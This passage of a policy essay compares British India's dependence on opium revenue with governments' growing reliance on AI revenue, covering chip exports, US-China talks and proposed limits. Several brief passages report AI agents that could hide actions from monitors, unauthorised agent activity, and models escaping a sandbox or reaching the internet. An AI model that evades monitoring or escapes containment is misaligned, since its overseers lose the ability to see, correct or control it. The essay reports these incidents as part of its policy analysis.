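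Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. They think the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like those of Norway, where oil provides about 30% of state revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it provides 75%. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average revenue of the OECD countries, most of which are rich. The United States is far from that point, since about 85% of its federal revenue comes from taxing people and their work, according to IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI*.

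*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to listen to them between elections. If AI replaces people in all these roles, citizens may keep the vote but lose most of their influence. Companies that grow rich from AI could also use their money to shape policy and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

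A state can get a large share of its revenue from companies without neglecting its people. Taiwan has long relied on companies for much of its tax revenue, yet Kulveit and colleagues cite it as a country where investment in education helped bring about democracy. Its companies needed skilled workers. Whether companies still need people therefore matters more than whether people or companies pay the tax.

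Both works are mainly about neglect, while the opium case is about delay. A government that cares about its citizens could also be slow to give up AI revenue, because the money pays for their hospitals and schools. California has already used such revenue to put off cuts to health services. A government that spends more on its people may find the revenue harder to give up.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should tax AI early, before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. If a government charged a fixed sum per token, its income would rise with the quantity sold, as it did with the pass fee on each chest of Malwa opium. An early tax could then create the dependence on revenue that early limits are meant to prevent, unless the rate were high enough to reduce use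 or the money stayed out of the ordinary budget.

### Weak points in the argument

Political scientists disagree about the resource curse. Most published studies support it, but some careful ones find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or even a benefit. Drago and Laine show how much countries differ by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were each ruled by one autocrat for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* lists Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

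Norway avoided the curse because it was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. This supports preparing early, though by building institutions as well as limiting the industry.

Lehne found that the government spent less on health and education in the parts of India that grew more poppy, even though it needed the growers for its opium revenue. The growers had no vote, and they could harvest opium without being able to read.

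The opium case also only partly supports the claim that dependence causes delay. The revenue made stopping more costly, but did not by itself determine when the trade ended. Fear of losing it helped defeat Lord Brassey's compromise in 1894, but the trade also continued through the surpluses of 1902 to 1905. In May 1911, Britain agreed to speed up the cuts just after a year of exceptionally high opium revenue.

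India gave up the China trade after relying on it for generations, so the case does not show that limits must come before dependence. But people may have to wait a long time if limits come later. India's last sales for China came 44 years after the Chinese government's offer of 1869.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *The Intelligence Curse* seemed to avoid the risk of human extinction. One author replied that they were writing mainly for other readers, and that lesser catastrophes were reason enough to make AI safer. The objection also matters for revenue, because a finance minister who believed that AI might kill everyone would have little reason to protect the tax receipts.

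### Existing comparisons with the East India Company

William Dalrymple, a historian of the East India Company, has warned that large American technology companies are gaining unchecked power like the Company's. According to Common Dreams' *Break Up Big Tech*, he thinks governments still have the tools to break them up but lack the nerve. In *Territory*, Bullas likens AI companies to the Company, but he compares opium with social media, which keeps people's attention to sell advertising.

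Both comparisons concern the power of private companies. Nobody else appears to have compared the Indian government's opium revenue with public revenue from AI, so critics have not yet had a chance to test the comparison made here.

### Who asks the question and who has the evidence

The India Office's wording of the Royal Commission's question left out China and any search for savings. The American and Chinese governments have also chosen a narrow agenda for their talks on AI (which the Trump administration calls "superintelligence"). In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he expected the two sides to use that November's talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. They had also agreed to warn each other of serious incidents.

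His list does not include a limit on how capable the models may become. Before the September summit that set up the talks, President Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Such talks could lead to better tests, but the participants are unlikely to conclude that companies should not build a particular model.

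As in the opium case, the people who make the product hold much of the evidence. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

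The reviewers could publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Unlike the Commission, they did not have to question hundreds of witnesses to find the weaknesses. But they could examine only what OpenAI gave them access to.

AI developers also talk about harm very differently from opium officials. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that warnings about the future help the industry. Unlike tobacco companies, which cast doubt on the evidence against them, AI companies flood the debate with possible dangers.

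If he is right, an inquiry could study superintelligence and overlook harms that people already suffer, much as the Commission left out smokers in China. But he was writing in April, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so some of the dangers were no longer hypothetical.

Tax revenue has had no obvious influence on US policy on selling chips to China. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured the sales, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line. If the government wanted the sales mainly for the revenue, the Treasury would probably have been keener on them.

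### "They'll make them themselves"

On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters that he would accept selling no chips to China. He then gave the usual argument against stopping sales, that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". In 1869 Temple had given almost the same reason for growing more poppy.

The strength of this argument depends on how quickly the buyer can replace the product. Chinese farmers could replace Indian opium by planting poppy the next season, but the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) said in a letter to Lutnick that Chinese chipmakers could not match Nvidia's output. Kessler, of the Commerce Department, had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American AI companies expected to install more than 14 million AI chips that year. These figures compare one Chinese manufacturer with a whole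 American industry, and the chips may differ in quality. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that China could not soon have replaced a large supply from Nvidia.

Some people who favour selling make the opposite argument, that Nvidia's chips would take customers from Chinese manufacturers and keep Chinese developers dependent on American software, as ChinaTalk's *H20 Drama* explains. In July 2025 Lutnick said the aim was to get those developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, and the word recalled the Opium Wars.

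Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that the plan conflicts with China's effort to become self-reliant. Chinese regulators have pressed companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips and told data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from domestic manufacturers. By November 2026 Bessent was saying that China had ordered few H200s, though he thought China's own chip industry was still many years behind. China today can refuse the foreign product, which the Qing government could not do after losing two wars.

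AI companies use a similar argument about each other. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but it rewrote this policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

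That is a reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't count against everyone stopping together. Pease's demand for "clean hands" is also harder to apply to AI, because a developer may sincerely believe that its rivals are less careful and that leaving the field to them would make the world more dangerous. But Temple also thought the Chinese were better off with his government's opium than with their own, so sincerity alone is not enough to justify continuing.

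A joint agreement would answer the objection. The United States and China announced their dialogue in September 2026, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Also in September, Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but they did not put this in any written statement.

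By the end of 1906, China was already proposing to Britain a timetable for ending the opium trade. The United States and China have not reached that stage in their talks on AI, and neither has publicly offered to build less of it.

### What inspectors could count

The agreements of 1907 and 1911 worked partly because Indian officials could count chests of opium. AI has no single comparable unit, but governments could count several things.

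| What to count | Nearest equivalent for opium | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips made or exported | Chests with numbered permits | Chips already in use, and better ways of using them |
| Large data centres and their electricity use | Acres under poppy | What the computers are doing, and for whom |
| Computing power used to train a model | Output of the opium factories | Anything the developer leaves out of its records |
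| Serious incidents | Reports from consuls and missionaries | Incidents that nobody notices or reports |

Chips look like the best thing to restrict, because far fewer producers can make advanced chips than could grow poppy. But a chip can work for years, unlike opium, which was used up when smoked, so the total number of chips in use could still grow even if governments cut sales by a tenth. Stocks of unsold opium nearly broke the 1911 agreement, and the chips already in data centres would be a much larger problem of the same kind.

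Governments would also need to know who was using the chips, because a Chinese company can rent computing power in another country without importing any chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department took steps against such rentals on 16 November.

The two governments would also have to agree on a starting point. The 2025 figures were 14 million new chips for the United States and 200,000 for Huawei. If each side cut its figure by a tenth, the United States would give up 1.4 million chips and Huawei 20,000, but the American supply would still be 70 times as large. China could object that the agreement made its disadvantage permanent. Equal percentages were easier to accept in 1907 because neither Britain nor China was trying to stay ahead of the other in opium.

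### Who would pay for stopping

The British Parliament condemned the opium trade, but Indian taxpayers bore the loss. With AI, too, one country could set a limit that cost another country more. If the United States restricted large data centres, companies would order fewer Korean memory chips, and South Korea would lose some of the tax revenue it now expects. Koreans would have no vote on the American decision, but they would have a weaker claim to compensation than Indians had, because their country chose this industry for itself and their government can negotiate for them.

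Investors would lose money sooner. According to the Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies*, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round from people who expect high returns. Like the opium merchants in Shanghai, they knew they were taking a risk. But a government may weaken its case by encouraging investment. In November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If a later government restricted data centres at home, their owners could reply that they had built where the president told them to.

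Trump also advised communities unhappy about data centres to make the companies pay, but "Don't shut them off". He was openly using public revenue as an argument for accepting AI. A town that funded its schools with the payments would then have a reason to keep a data centre it had not wanted. In the midterm elections that month, voters in both parties had shown they opposed unlimited construction, so this argument does not always work.

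Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A majority that backed these measures would have to decide whether to replace the income that states, workers and other countries would lose or leave them to absorb the cost, which is the problem Sir Robert Fowler raised over opium in 1891.

### Harm at home as well as abroad

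Officials in Calcutta could defend the revenue from opium exports without expecting their own families to smoke the drug. A government that allowed a dangerous AI system might suffer from it as much as anyone else, which should give that government a stronger reason to stop than the Government of India had.

Other harms from AI could follow the opium pattern more closely. People might lose their jobs in a country with no large AI companies to tax, while another country's government collected most of the revenue. That government would be in much the same position as Calcutta, because much of the harm would fall outside its borders.

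AI could also weaken the people who might press a government to act. British voters forced opium back onto the agenda in 1906, and the trade had not reduced their power over Parliament. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state with AI would need its citizens less and could watch them more closely. If so, a long delay would prolong the harm and also make a successful campaign against it less likely.

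### Wide benefits and uncertain dangers

In the Commons, Pease could read out reports from doctors who had treated opium smokers. Nobody can produce similar evidence about superintelligence, and people disagree about the danger for reasons unrelated to money. Trump has consistently dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, even though two leading AI companies have warned of this danger.

This uncertainty would make the influence of revenue harder to detect, because an official could ask for more evidence to protect a budget or out of honest doubt about the danger. The same official may also have both motives, as Lyall did.

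AI is also useful in many more ways than the opium that India exported. Few people would want to phase it out, so opium is a better comparison for a particular dangerous AI product than for AI as a whole. India kept producing medical opium after it stopped supplying smokers. A government could likewise forbid certain military uses of AI, or the training of more powerful models, and still let companies sell the models they already had.

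A limit of this kind might cost the treasury little at first. It could cost more later if investors were counting on profits from the forbidden models, because share prices would fall and governments would collect less capital gains tax. The loss would still be much smaller than if they gave up all taxes on companies that sell chips, software and computing power.

### When the government itself uses AI

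The Government of India needed opium for revenue but not for its administrative work, so to end the trade it only had to replace the income. A government that used AI to check tax returns, draft laws or plan military operations would have to replace that work as well as the revenue if it gave up AI.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect governments to adopt AI in this way. It may be cheaper than employing officials, and rival states may gain an advantage by using it. Rulers may also prefer AI because it does not refuse orders or build a following. After some years, a department might no longer employ anyone who could do its work without AI.

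Armies could become dependent even sooner. Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations if nobody had clearly defined which decisions people must make. Requiring people to take part does not fully solve this, because a tired officer may approve whatever the system suggests.

This kind of dependence would make a sudden ban very disruptive. It would be less of an obstacle to limiting new models, since departments could keep using the old ones. Governments could also keep enough trained staff to work without AI, though they would have to pay for people they seldom needed.

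### A ten-year timetable

Opium was much the same drug in 1917 as in 1907, so the gradual phase-out prolonged the harm, but the kind of harm stayed the same. AI models may improve a great deal over a ten-year timetable, and inspectors could spend the second half of it enforcing limits designed for systems that no longer mattered. A three-year trial like Britain's might also be too long if a model proved dangerous in its first week.

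The United States has changed its rules on chip exports to China so often, most recently in November 2026, that China would have reason to doubt an American promise to keep to such a timetable until 2036.

The reductions might also never begin. Britain agreed to act only after opium's share of Indian revenue had shrunk, but South Korea expects its chip revenue to keep rising. Drago and Laine argue that an AI state would have less reason than an oil state to develop other industries, because AI cannot run out.

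Indian opium never ran out, but Chinese growers still took much of its market. Chinese chipmakers or cheaper models could reduce the profits of today's leading AI companies in the same way. Governments that had prepared for a fall in revenue might then find it easier to accept limits on AI, though competitors would by then be supplying the market.

### The pauses and talks of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September another model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company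 resumed training on 1 October after testing and repairing its defences.

These pauses are evidence against the view that anyone who earns money from AI will refuse to stop. The *Financial Times* column had argued that investors would push out executives who were too cautious, yet Sam Altman was still leading OpenAI in late October. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI could keep selling the models it had already released. It also had a commercial reason to fix a system that its own agents could escape. The opium merchants of 1912 had likewise asked for a pause in sales to protect their trade.

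Trump's request that AI companies not slow down seems to fit the revenue argument better, but the reason he gave was that the United States must stay ahead of China. The federal government collects very little from the chip tariff, and he was willing to give up even that by ending the sales. He may well care about investment, share prices and economic growth, but these interests are broader than the public revenue that officials in Calcutta were defending.

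Trump's position had shifted by November, when he announced the joint guardrails, although the United States had not become less dependent on AI. He was facing criticism over technology outages, and voters had just shown their opposition to unlimited data centres. It is unclear how far he had changed his mind, because during the same trip he said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

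Public revenue therefore explains little about either OpenAI's pauses or Trump's decisions. South Korea would be a better place to look for the influence of revenue, because its chip taxes are now large enough to matter. If the United States and China proposed a limit on large data centres, Korean ministers would have to say whether they supported it. Their private budget papers would be a better guide than their speeches to whether they were worried about the danger of AI or the loss of tax.
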